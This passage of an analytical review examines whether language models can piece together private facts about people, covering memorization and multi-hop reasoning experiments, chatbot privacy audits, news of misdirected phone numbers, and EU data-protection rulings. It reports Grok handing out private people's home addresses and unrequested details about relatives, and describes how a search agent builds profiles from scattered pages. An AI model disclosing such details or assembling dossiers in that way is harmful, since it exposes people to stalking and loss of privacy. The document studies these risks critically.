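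Near-copies in the training data explained most of the surviving texts. One of these texts came from a genealogy site that uses the same sentences for every surname, and another was a plant description in a standard format. The researchers searched the training data for versions of some randomly chosen survivors and found near-copies every time. They then tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target. About 1% of the sequences survived this filter, and more of them were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. The filter also removed about 31% of the training data, which few developers would accept. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively composed a deleted text without the help of near-copies or simple patterns.

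*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the exact-deletion design with OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. Many of the memorized texts were software licenses and other boilerplate, which contain little information about anyone's private life.

Liu and colleagues also deliberately tried to make models assemble a text. They chose passages of about 250 tokens that were too recent for the models to have seen, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They made up to 2,000 damaged versions of each passage and fine-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion weights on them. When they replaced about half the tokens in every version at random, even the smallest model learned to recite the original. When each version had only one intact chunk of 25 tokens surrounded by random filler, the models mostly failed, but some succeeded with chunks of 100 tokens.

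The chunk experiment resembles recombination more closely, because each document holds a different piece, but it is also the one that worked badly. The damaged versions are more like bad photocopies of the whole passage. In both cases, someone needed the complete text to prepare the fragments, whereas no one had written down Ruth's transplant before the model stated it.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, reject the conclusion that word-for-word output is poor evidence of memorization. They count text as training text if the training data contains a near-copy of it, and they argue that testers should compare a model's performance on training text and on similar text that can't have been in its training data. On Wikipedia articles, OLMo 2 32B produced the next ten tokens of unseen text about 24% as often as those of training text. A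 ten-token match can therefore occur because the text is predictable, just as a correct answer about Ruth's religion can be a guess. If we accept their definition, most of what Liu and colleagues observed was memorization of near-copies, and recombination has to be shown with facts instead of wording.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can work out a fact from many documents that only hint at it. They replaced the names of five cities, including Paris, with code numbers such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on sentences that gave the distance or direction from a coded city to a known one without identifying the coded city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so the model couldn't get the answer from a nearby city. The researchers also added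 small errors to the distances so that they wouldn't match figures the model had already memorized.

The model gave the right name 56% of the time on average when asked which city the code number stood for, without seeing any of the training sentences again or writing out any reasoning. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked which food people commonly eat in the coded city, with dishes from neighboring countries as alternatives, it gave the correct dish an average probability of 57%.

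To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers also measured how often the model gave the same answer when they asked about the other code numbers. The model did clearly better than this baseline.

Other tasks involved hidden mathematical functions and biased coins. A model has to combine at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The researchers could correctly classify 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4 from the probabilities the models gave. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Performance was poor on the hardest task, which was to identify a mixture of two unnamed functions.

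This is the clearest demonstration that a model can output a fact that was in none of its training documents. But it required about 5,000 sentences per city, all on one narrow subject, and the researchers doubted that the models of 2024 could do this in more complex, realistic settings. A private person rarely leaves thousands of clues to a single fact, though someone who has posted every day for ten years might do so for their home town or job.

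*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classifies this result as inductive reasoning, finding a common pattern in a set of observations. Every distance sentence was a weak clue to the same answer, so the model could miss some and still find it. For Ruth's transplant, however, each page supplies one link in a chain, and if the model doesn't know one link, the others are useless.

### Joining separate facts

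Researchers study such chains with two-step questions, for example "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" To answer, a model has to know whom Russ married and where that person was born. This is hard to test with famous people. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" because her name often appears near it, without knowing her birth year or where the Games were held that year. The paper therefore excludes questions if the person and the answer might have appeared together in the training data.

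In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up 693 sets of three names, each consisting of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birthplace. They fine-tuned four models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o) on 30 rewordings of every fact. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included worked answers to the two-step question of where the person's spouse was born. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 sets, for which the two facts had only appeared separately.

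All four models knew the individual facts and usually joined them correctly when they could write out their steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. The researchers tried storing the first fact in an earlier part of the network than the second, and training the model to represent the spouse internally, but neither worked.

Their later experiments show that immediate answers are possible under other conditions. These used Llama 3 8B.

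| Where the two facts came from | Accuracy when the model answered immediately |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, in separate documents | Chance level |
| Fine-tuning, in the same document | Above chance |
| The prompt, mixed with facts about ten other sets | Above chance |
| One from fine-tuning, one from the model's original training | About 20% |

For the last row, Balesni and colleagues trained the model on facts such as an invented person's favorite programming language, then asked it who created that language. The model correctly recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the older ones. Because the people were invented, the combined answer couldn't have been in its training data.

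So a join is easier if one of the facts is common knowledge. If a web page mentioned that Ruth takes tacrolimus, a drug that doctors mainly prescribe to transplant patients, a model would need only that one fact about her, because it would have learned what the drug is for from thousands of other pages. The join involving the Thursday clinic is much harder, because probably only the hospital's own site explains what the clinic is.

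Newer models are better at answering immediately, without writing out their reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. (He was 86, so the answer is radon.) Hardly anyone would write that combination down, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the answer. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%, which was better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

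Ruth's case has three links: her name to her job, the job to the clinic, and the clinic to the transplant. But her facts are obscure, while the test used facts the models already knew. If a model recalled each of her three facts half the time, independently of the others, it would recall all three only one time in eight.

For privacy, the results with written steps matter more than the failures without them. Many current chatbots write out their reasoning before they answer, so a model that can't connect the facts on Ruth's pages directly may still connect them by writing a few sentences first. The test questions made this easier, because a phrase like "Russ's spouse" identifies which facts to connect. A stranger who only asks "What do you know about Ruth Aldermoor?" doesn't give the model that help.

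### Biographies, chats and patient records

The facts in these experiments are not very personal. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, used more realistic personal data and trained their models from scratch, which is closer to how commercial developers work than fine-tuning is. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each model had two versions, one trained on the web text alone and one trained on the same text with additions. These included biographies generated from a template, giving details such as birthplace, university, birthday and email address. The researchers inserted each biography a randomly chosen number of times, between 0 and 256.

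When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the questioner already knew most of the biography. Accuracy was much lower if the questioner knew only the name. Training on 500 billion tokens weakened the effect for the same number of copies. When the inserted texts appeared only in the first quarter of a smaller model's training, the model had forgotten them by the end.

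The researchers also trained versions on paraphrased biographies instead of identical copies. These models still gave personal details accurately. With many repetitions, the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases was better at answering from a name alone than the one trained on identical copies. Paraphrases had little effect in the mosaic memory experiments, but Shilov and colleagues tested how well a model memorizes one particular wording, while Wei and colleagues tested whether it had learned the fact. Varied wording seems to weaken memorization of the exact text but help the model learn the fact.

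A model can therefore contain a person's details even though it can't recite any page about them. This isn't yet recombination, because each paraphrase restated the whole biography and the model didn't have to connect anything.

The *Hubble* chats come closer. Wei and colleagues added conversations to the training data in which each speaker's remarks reflect a persona, such as a set of hobbies and family circumstances. Each speaker had a random username. The researchers then tested the models with ten-choice questions. When a question gave a username and asked for the matching persona, accuracy was close to chance. When it gave the persona and asked for the username, the larger model's best accuracy was 34%, compared with 10% for guessing, and this was for chats that appeared 64 times in its training data.

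Whether a model discloses personal information can thus depend on the direction of the question. A tester might get nothing useful from "What is Ruth Aldermoor's medical history?" when the model would still answer "Which piano tuner in Galway has had a kidney transplant?" Related experiments have found that models trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that start from B.

The potential harm is greater with medical records. In *Fragments to Facts*, Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who knows one or two things about a patient and has access to a model fine-tuned on patient data. The attacker might know that the patient has high blood pressure and want to find out whether the patient also has osteoarthritis. Earlier attacks usually assumed that the attacker had a long, exact extract from the record. Using medical and legal examples, the researchers showed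 that unordered fragments can be enough. One of their methods scores a suspected condition with a ratio of probabilities, and the other makes that ratio more stable by using information from outside the model. Both were competitive with a classifier trained on labeled data of the same kind, which an ordinary attacker would not have.

High blood pressure and osteoarthritis are both common in older people, so a method that names the second condition in this example may only be guessing from how common it is. The conditions may also come from one record. If so, the model has leaked part of the record's content without reproducing its wording, which is serious for the patient but involves less assembly than the example of Ruth's three pages.

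### Fragments in the prompt

If the user supplies the fragments, the model doesn't have to recall them. Balesni and colleagues found that this was enough for Llama 3 8B to join some pairs of facts immediately, without fine-tuning. They suggest that presenting both facts together helps.

Models don't always combine facts more easily from a prompt than from training data. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it, and didn't let it write out any reasoning. It failed almost completely on the city task. Two clear facts in a prompt are easy to connect, but combining many noisy distances takes a calculation that the model can't do without writing out the steps.

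In the best-known work on this kind of inference, *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 real Reddit users and asked for attributes such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Human readers had labeled the profiles to provide the correct answers, so the score measures agreement with careful human judgment rather than verified facts, and it covers only attributes those readers felt able to judge. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its score is best read as a minimum for what a capable model can infer from a person's comments.

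*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond inferring an author's attributes to working out who the author is. One test matched accounts on the technology forum Hacker News with LinkedIn profiles. The best result across all the tests was 68% of the possible matches, at a setting where 90% of the proposed matches were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. The researchers checked the matches using forum users who had linked the two accounts themselves, and such people may be easier to identify than those who try to stay anonymous.

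Ruth's case depends on the same step, because something has to connect the newspaper's unnamed runner with her. A model that can match an anonymous account to a named profile has a good chance of making that connection too, if it is given both pages.

### From invented people to real ones

These experiments show that models can recombine facts. GPT-3.5 named a city that none of its training sentences identified, and four models combined facts about invented people that they had learned only separately. A developer therefore can't dismiss a complaint like Ruth's by showing that no page in the training data mentions a transplant.

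We can't tell from the experiments how often this happens to real people, partly because the researchers invented the facts. That made the results convincing, since a correct answer was unlikely to be a lucky guess. With a real person it often could be, a problem Staufer and Morehouse had with gender and hair color. Invented people also tend to have distinctive names and consistent biographies, whereas the real Ruth has a near-namesake who is married to a cellist, and a model might attach the transplant to the wrong woman. Russ's marriage also appeared in 30 rewordings, while the newspaper mentioned the Thursday clinic only once.

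The small size of the models is harder to interpret. In *Hubble* the larger model memorized personal details after fewer repetitions, and GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at inferring hidden facts, so we might expect a commercial model to recombine facts better than most of the models here. But commercial developers also train on far more text, and more text diluted the inserted biographies. We can't tell from a model trained on 500 billion tokens whether a fact that appears once among many trillions leaves a usable trace.

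Chatbots also differ from bare models in ways that none of these designs cover. They can search the web, so they don't need to remember the newspaper report, and companies train them to refuse some questions about private individuals. Web search makes an answer about Ruth's transplant more likely and refusal training makes it less likely, so only tests of the chatbots themselves can show which effect is stronger.

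## What deployed chatbots say about real people

Outsiders can't inspect the training data of ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok (the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI), so they can't remove a page about Ruth and retrain the model. They have to infer from the answers where the information came from. Researchers can question a model about people whose details they know, or ask those people what they think of the results. Journalists usually start from a single bad answer and try to trace its source. Either way, it is hard to tell whether the chatbot had memorized the information, guessed it or looked it up.

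### Probing a model with a name

Staufer and Morehouse based their audit on Wikidata, a public database of facts, and chose 50 attributes ranging from eye color to employer and medical condition. For each attribute they used up to five sentences with the same meaning, such as "Ruth Aldermoor lives in Galway" and "Ruth Aldermoor is based in Galway." A researcher can measure the probability that an open model assigns to each sentence. Companies that sell access to closed models generally don't allow this, so the researchers cut the last word of each sentence down to its first two letters ("Ruth Aldermoor lives in Ga") and told the model to correct it.

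The researchers also sent each sentence with 20 random fragments in place of the true one, so a single attribute took at least 105 probes. A program then ranked the completions, mainly by how often they came up. If the model produced "Galway" in most of the probes, even after "Be" or "Lo", that would count as a strong association between Ruth and the city. The researchers called a result confident if one value dominated. They also ran the sentences with "This person" instead of a name, to subtract what the model would produce for anybody.

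To check that the method worked, the researchers compared 100 famous people with 100 invented ones, whose names combined common first names and surnames. The eight models were GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0, Grok-3, Cohere's Command A and three small open models. Confidence was higher for the famous people, most clearly with GPT-5 and Grok-3. For both GPT-4o and GPT-5, at least 83% of the birth dates given for famous people were correct. Luck can't explain this, because even if the two-digit fragment revealed the day, a random guess at the month and year would be right only about once in 1,200 tries.

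A model can give consistent answers that are wrong. Many of the models kept answering "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1", the North American dialing code, for phone numbers. Precision for medical conditions, stepparents and net worth was often below 20%, even though the people in question were famous.

### How much of it is guesswork?

The researchers then let 303 EU residents test GPT-4o with their own names. Each participant chose three attributes, typed in the true values and judged the results. They rated 45% of the model's top answers as correct. Eleven attributes reached 60%. The table shows the seven of these that participants chose most often, followed by six attributes that did not reach 60%.

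| Attribute | Participants who chose it | Correct | Had seen or put it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% | 66% |
| Eye color | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Hair color | 43 | 72% | 65% |
| Languages spoken | 30 | 63% | 73% |
| Citizenship | 28 | 62% | 62% |
| Academic degree | 23 | 17% | 87% |
| Employer | 7 | 14% | 57% |
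| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% | 33% |
| Phone number | 4 | 0% | 50% |

The other four successes are facial hair, place of education, awards received and number of people killed. Only three participants asked about awards. Eight asked how many people they had killed, and the model was right about seven, presumably by answering zero.

Much of the rest looks like guessing too. A first name usually reveals a person's gender, and a surname often suggests a language and a nationality. A program that answered "heterosexual" every time would probably have done about as well on sexual orientation as GPT-4o did. Consistent with this, accuracy was 50% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% among those who thought it didn't.

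Accuracy was 46% for rare names and 50% for common ones. If the model were recalling pages about these people, it should have been more accurate for rare names, because fewer people share them.

One comparison does suggest memory. Answers were right 61% of the time for attributes that participants had seen or put online, and 32% of the time for the others. However, the attributes that people put online include easy ones such as gender. Occupation is a better test because it is often online and hard to guess from a name, and GPT-4o got it right for only two of the 30 people who tried. (The fill-in format is partly to blame, since it tends to shorten answers of several words, which puts many job titles and employers at a disadvantage.)

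The design of the probes also weakens the argument that GPT-4o's fairly good results on blue eyes show it wasn't simply guessing. Some probes contained the first two letters of the right answer. The random fragments always included a vowel, so they could never be "bl", "br" or "gr". For a participant with blue eyes, the probes might therefore include "bl" but never the first two letters of "brown", "green" or "gray".

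Subtracting the "This person" results should cancel some of this help. A hint was also not always enough, since GPT-4o got nobody's height right in 47 attempts even though the probes included the first two characters. But two letters reveal far more when there are only a few possible answers, as with eye color.

The invented people don't settle the matter either, because they have no true eye color. The researchers could measure how consistent the model's answers about them were, but not how often they were right. A stricter control would replace each participant's name with another name of the same gender and nationality, then score the answers against the participant's real details. If accuracy stayed the same, the model would have had no information specific to the participants.

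Names and base rates explain most of GPT-4o's success with ordinary people, and any knowledge of individuals is hard to detect in these results. The audit provides even less evidence about recombination, because a fact pieced together from three pages would look the same as one copied from a single page.

The zeros for medical conditions and phone numbers are not very reassuring, because so few people tested them. A model that correctly named a quarter of people's medical conditions would miss all nine about one time in 13. The researchers also used only GPT-4o for this part, to save money. Among famous people, the larger models did far better than the small ones, averaging 0.48 against 0.22 on a scale that combines precision with completeness. All eight models are now old, and their successors may give more correct details about private people than GPT-4o did.

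### What people made of the answers

Before building the final version of the tool, Staufer and Morehouse surveyed 155 other EU residents. Fewer than 5% thought language models couldn't answer personal questions about them. When asked how a model might answer them, 68% pointed to their own social media posts, and 37% thought it could guess accurately from patterns. On a four-point scale, they were most concerned about a model producing their phone number (3.6), home address (3.5) or medical condition (3.4).

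The 303 participants who saw actual answers were much calmer. They called only 4% of the answers a privacy violation and were unsure about another 9%. Even among correct answers, they called only 5% a violation. The most common reaction was "neutral". Yet when asked, 72% of participants said they would want popular models to erase or correct their personal data.

These results are less contradictory than they look. Participants mostly checked harmless attributes, and fewer than 3% chose their medical condition or phone number. The question about erasure also followed a short explanation of the right to be forgotten and mentioned no drawbacks. Most people will accept a right to correct mistakes if it has no drawbacks, whether or not they have seen anything that upset them.

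The participants also saw the answers about themselves on their own screens. Contextual integrity gives them little reason to object, because telling a woman her own eye color sends the information to someone who already has it. Ruth, by contrast, would object that a stranger learned about her kidney. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people about scenarios in which a stranger investigates someone. The respondents rated conclusions assembled from several sources as more invasive than inferences from a single source, and those as more invasive than directly searchable details. But they disagreed sharply about whether looking through public information is invasive at all. They seem to have objected more to what the stranger could conclude than to the stranger reading the information.

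A random sample of 303 people would give a margin of error of about five percentage points around the 72%, but this sample wasn't random. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. The participants were mostly young and male, and people from Poland and Portugal were overrepresented. They were also willing to give their full names to a privacy experiment, which more cautious people might have refused to do. The survey is good evidence that many Europeans like the idea of control, but not that 72% of them do.

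### Facts that a chatbot looks up

Chatbots can be much more accurate about real people when they can search the web. Chen and colleagues recruited 30 consenting first authors of papers at a computer science conference and gave a range of models each person's name and main affiliation. Without search, GPT-4o made about four claims per person, and human checkers found none that was both true and about the right person. With search, 71% of its claims were correct, and when it could also reason at length, 92% were.

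The score of zero is compatible with the 45% in the audit by Staufer and Morehouse because the two studies tested different kinds of facts. The audit's participants chose from a fixed list that included gender and eye color, whereas Chen and colleagues required facts that tied the model's answer to a particular person. GPT-4o could guess facts of the first kind but could provide almost none of the second until it could search.

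Some models got few facts right even with a search tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with both search and reasoning, got only 4% of its facts right, and DeepSeek R1 got 5%. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 70% of the requests and Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder refused 97%. With search, refusals fell to zero for nearly all the models, though Gemini's separate deep research mode refused every request.

The researchers also built an agent, a program that repeatedly calls a language model and lets it use tools. It starts with a name, searches, extracts facts from the promising pages and uses them to write the next searches. For Ruth, the first search might find the hall's staff page. The agent could then search for the hall's piano tuner instead of her name, which might lead it to the newspaper report, and the phrase "Thursday clinic" could prompt it to look up the hospital. An ordinary search for Ruth's name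 would not find the newspaper report, because the report doesn't name her.

| Method | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without search | 4 | 0% | 4 seconds |
| GPT-4o with search | 8 | 71% | 13 seconds |
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Chen and colleagues define their deepest category of information as patterns and conclusions that no single source contains, which is close to recombined personal data. In their example, a user posts a screenshot of a security conference's acceptance email with the name blacked out and says it is for a first paper. Another of the user's posts praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the user's city. If that city has only one university, the conference's public list of papers can reveal who the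 user is.

That join is more realistic than most in controlled experiments, and the agent didn't have to remember any of the pages. The accuracy figures don't measure how often joins of this kind succeed, because they also count simple facts such as an email address. The researchers chose academics because their public records are plentiful and easy to check, and they describe this as a worst case. An agent would have much less to work with if it searched for a piano tuner with three web pages, and it would not find the transplant if one page were missing.

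### Home addresses on request

Users can get a private person's home address from a deployed chatbot without building an agent. In *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré describes a December 2025 test in which the news site Futurism gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who weren't public figures. The prompts were as simple as a name followed by the word "address". Grok gave a correct, current home address for ten of the names, an old address for seven and a correct work address for four. In about a dozen cases, it gave details of other people, often a list of namesakes. It refused outright only once.

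Grok also gave information that nobody had requested, such as phone numbers, email addresses and the names of relatives, including children. Harrison Dupré reports that Grok seemed to cross-reference people-search databases with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records.

Some parts of these answers are closer to recombined personal data than others. Sherman (2026) points out in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that Grok's answers cited a data broker as the source of at least some of the home addresses. Data brokers collect and sell personal information, and their pages often list a name and an address together, so Grok would only have had to copy such a page. It comes closer to recombination if it takes a job from one site and relatives from another and attributes them to the same person. That match can be wrong, as the lists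 of namesakes show.

Even so, a dossier of copied facts can do serious harm. It helps stalkers by removing the practical obscurity that the US Supreme Court recognized in scattered records. The ten current home addresses Grok gave show that its safeguards were failing, though 33 names are too few to estimate how often it did this.

Three other chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, declined comparable requests from Futurism. In January 2026, Sherman asked Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI whether they could provide "someone's home address", and all four refused. This was an easy test because the question named no one. When Sherman asked where else to find an address, Gemini named several people-search sites. ChatGPT mentioned such services in general and listed ten when Sherman asked for them.

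These habits may not last, or may depend on the person. In May 2026, a Gizmodo journalist asked five chatbots for his own phone number. This time Grok refused, as did Claude, Perplexity and Gemini, but ChatGPT gave him a number he no longer uses. He thinks it came from a PDF of a public-records request he had made in 2016. ChatGPT also gave him an old address from the same document. When he asked for another number in California, it gave him one that belonged to someone else with the same name.

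Gemini wouldn't give him his number, but it named him when he typed in a number he gives out freely and asked whose it was. In the *Hubble* experiments, the direction of a question affected what a model could recall. Here it may have affected whether a safeguard applied. A tester who only gave names and asked for numbers would have missed the disclosure.

### Phone numbers that reach the wrong person

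News reports are a skewed sample of incidents. People learn of a wrong phone number because a stranger calls it, and they may learn of a false statement because it is outrageous, as when a Norwegian man complained that ChatGPT had called him a murderer. But if a chatbot correctly told someone about Ruth's transplant, nothing would alert her. So we should expect to hear about many misdirected calls and very few successful joins, however common each is.

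In May 2026, Eileen Guo of *MIT Technology Review* reported on people who were getting calls because chatbots had given out their phone numbers. According to Gizmodo's account, one was a software developer in Israel who received customer service calls after Gemini gave out his number. Guo also covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026) describes that research as ongoing.

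Besides the pharmacy and the bicycle, people who called Fernando, the Spanish engineer, wanted a laser treatment, a delivery of mangoes and a job as a cook, Radar Digital reports. Fernando has had the number since 2021 and suspects that a company used it before him. One old listing could explain calls for one company, but not easily for so many unrelated ones. The variety fits better with Hernández-Orallo's suggestion that some digits recur, much as the audited models fell back on "+1". The callers lost some privacy too. One sent Fernando details of a health treatment, with a name and photograph.

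The case of Meta's assistant and the train company is the best one for comparing explanations. *The Guardian* reported in June 2025 that a passenger in England had asked the assistant in WhatsApp for a rail helpline and got a stranger's mobile number. Meta told the newspaper that the number was publicly available and had the same first five digits as the train company's real customer service number. The stranger had put it on his business website.

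The assistant could have copied the number from that website, either from memory or through a search. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) shows that models do memorize contact details. The researchers gave models the text that came just before each of 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet) in the training data. Pythia-6.9b, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, reproduced 13.6% of them exactly, and a version with 160 million weights reproduced 2.7%. The passenger, however, asked an ordinary question and didn't supply the text from the stranger's website. If the assistant simply copied the number, the matching digits would also have to be a coincidence, and an unrelated number would rarely match because British mobile numbers have several hundred possible five-digit openings.

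If the assistant correctly produced the first five digits of the helpline and invented the other six, that would explain why the man's number starts with the same digits. Many of the million possible numbers are in use, and any of those would have caused the same trouble, so the tiny probability of producing this particular man's number isn't the relevant one. But chance doesn't explain why the number was also on a public page. If, say, one mobile number in 50 is on a public page, this would be a one-in-50 coincidence.

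A mixture of the two explains both facts. The assistant may have begun with the helpline's digits and then continued with another number it had learned that starts the same way. After five shared digits, a language model has two plausible continuations, and the wrong one may be more probable. This seems most likely, though it rests on two reported facts and a guess about how many numbers are public. Even if the assistant did join two strings of digits, the answer would not be recombined personal data, because the complete number already appeared on a page and the claim about whose number it was would be false.

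*The Guardian* reported that the assistant gave contradictory accounts, including that it had generated the number from patterns and that it might have pulled it from a database. These accounts are themselves predicted text, so they are not evidence of where the number came from.

Web search makes it even harder to establish where the number came from. If the assistant could search, an investigator who later finds the number online can't tell whether the assistant got it from the live page, from an old copy in the training data or from neither. Failing to find it also proves little, because the page may have disappeared or rank too low to notice. Repeating the question isn't a fair test either, because the search results, the model or its safeguards may have changed.

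Links in the answer would narrow down the possible causes, as they did with Grok and the data broker. But a link shows only that the chatbot had a page available, and the model could still have completed a number from memory. Separating these causes would require the log of what the chatbot retrieved, the exact version of the model and a way to rerun the question with search turned off, as Chen and colleagues did with their 30 academics. Meta may have all three for the helpline question, but the man who received the call has none of them.

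## Whether the law treats inferred and generated facts as personal data

The man who got the call about trains can't find out how Meta's assistant arrived at his number, but that may not matter under European law. The GDPR covers any information that relates to an identifiable person, whether a company copied it or its software worked it out. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final word on what the GDPR means, has confirmed that opinions and deductions about people can be personal data in several cases, though none involved a language model.

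Regulators mostly agree that a chatbot's answers about real people count as personal data. They disagree about whether the model's weights contain personal data before anyone types a question.

### A residence file and an exam script

In the first important case, *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), the CJEU ruled against three applicants for Dutch residence permits who wanted to see an internal document in which a case officer explains a proposed decision to a senior colleague. The document lists facts about the applicant, such as date of birth, nationality and religion, and then assesses them under immigration law. The Court held that the facts were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the analysis was at most information about how the authority had applied the law to the applicant's situation. It also reasoned that people have a right to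 see their data so that they can check it and have mistakes corrected, and an applicant can check a date of birth in this way but not a legal argument. Bloomberg Law's *The European Court of Justice's Key Decision Endorsing a Narrow Definition* (2014) noted that some regulators had wanted a broader definition.

The Court's reason for leaving out legal analysis doesn't apply to the sentence about Ruth's transplant, because Ruth can check that sentence. A chatbot company might still try to rely on the ruling, since the sentence is also a conclusion, which the model reached by applying a general rule about the Thursday clinic to facts about one person. The ruling might exclude part of the reasoning that a chatbot writes out before it answers, such as a general remark about what kidney clinics do, but any facts about Ruth in that reasoning would still be personal data.

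Three years later, in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU took a much broader view. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and asked for his script. The accountants' institute refused to hand it over, and the Irish regulator declined to investigate. The Court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. It said that "any information" includes opinions and assessments, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The examiner's comments met all three conditions, because they described Nowak's performance, were written to evaluate him, and could decide whether he entered the profession.

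Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them, and one link is enough. "Ruth Aldermoor has had a kidney transplant" relates to Ruth through its content. A lender might ask a chatbot whether to trust her with a loan and be told that self-employed piano tuners often have irregular incomes. The content of that answer is about piano tuners in general, but the lender's purpose and the answer's likely effect still link it to Ruth.

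Several smaller points in *Nowak* also apply to generated text. The same information can relate to more than one person, so the phone number that the chatbot gave for Ruth relates to both her and the retired bus driver who answers it. The judges gave an example of inaccurate data in which two exam scripts are mixed up and one candidate's answers are attributed to another. A chatbot makes much the same mistake when it names another woman's husband as Ruth's. The exam questions were not Nowak's personal data, even though his answers made no sense without them. Similarly, the inference about Ruth depends on the hospital's page about its Thursday clinic, but that page is not about any person.

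Critics think this definition covers too much. In *The law of everything*, Purtova (2018) argued that as data analysis improves, almost any information could relate to someone through its purpose or effect, and data protection law would then apply to everything. Language models make her warning more pressing because they can connect scraps of text that nobody would have associated with a person before. But her objection applies mainly to such scraps. It is hard to see how a sensible definition of personal data could exclude a sentence that gives a woman's name and medical history.

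### Sensitive facts deduced from ordinary ones

The GDPR prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. A company could largely avoid this rule if the rule covered only facts that somebody had stated outright.

The CJEU closed most of that gap in *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), which lawyers usually call *OT*. As Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains, a Lithuanian law made people who received public funds declare their interests, and the authorities published the declarations online, including the name of each person's spouse or partner. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* points out that such a name isn't sensitive in itself but could reveal the sexual orientation of the person declaring it. The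 Court held that publishing data likely to indirectly disclose a sensitive fact counts as processing sensitive data. According to a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the judges thought any other reading would treat some kinds of sensitive data differently from others.

In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, *Lindenapotheke*, the Court added that the deduction doesn't have to be certain. An order for medicines can be health data about the customer even though the medicines may be for somebody else.

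These rulings fit the answer about Ruth's transplant well. A company could reply that she revealed the transplant herself by running in a public race with fellow patients, because there is an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. But the Court requires a clear and deliberate act by the person concerned. Ruth only ran in the race, and the reporter who wrote about it didn't name her, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

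It is much harder to say how far back the label "sensitive" should reach. The European Data Protection Board, in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), cites a ruling against Meta on bulk data collection. Under that ruling, if a company can't separate out the sensitive items when it collects the data, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. If the hall's staff page and the race report counted as health data because a model can combine them, almost any large copy of the web would be an unlawful collection unless an exception covered it.

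The Court probably didn't intend this in *OT*, where a reader could draw the inference from a single declaration. Three publishers each hold only one of the pieces about Ruth. A reasonable limit would treat the pieces as sensitive only for someone who has all of them and could realistically combine them. That would protect the concert hall, but it would give little protection to a developer who has copied all three pages.

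### Who has to be able to identify her

The race report raises a further difficulty because it mentions a piano tuner without naming her. The judges in *Nowak* recalled that the information identifying a person doesn't all have to be held by one person. But that leaves open whether a text is personal data for everybody who reads it or only for those who can work out whom it describes.

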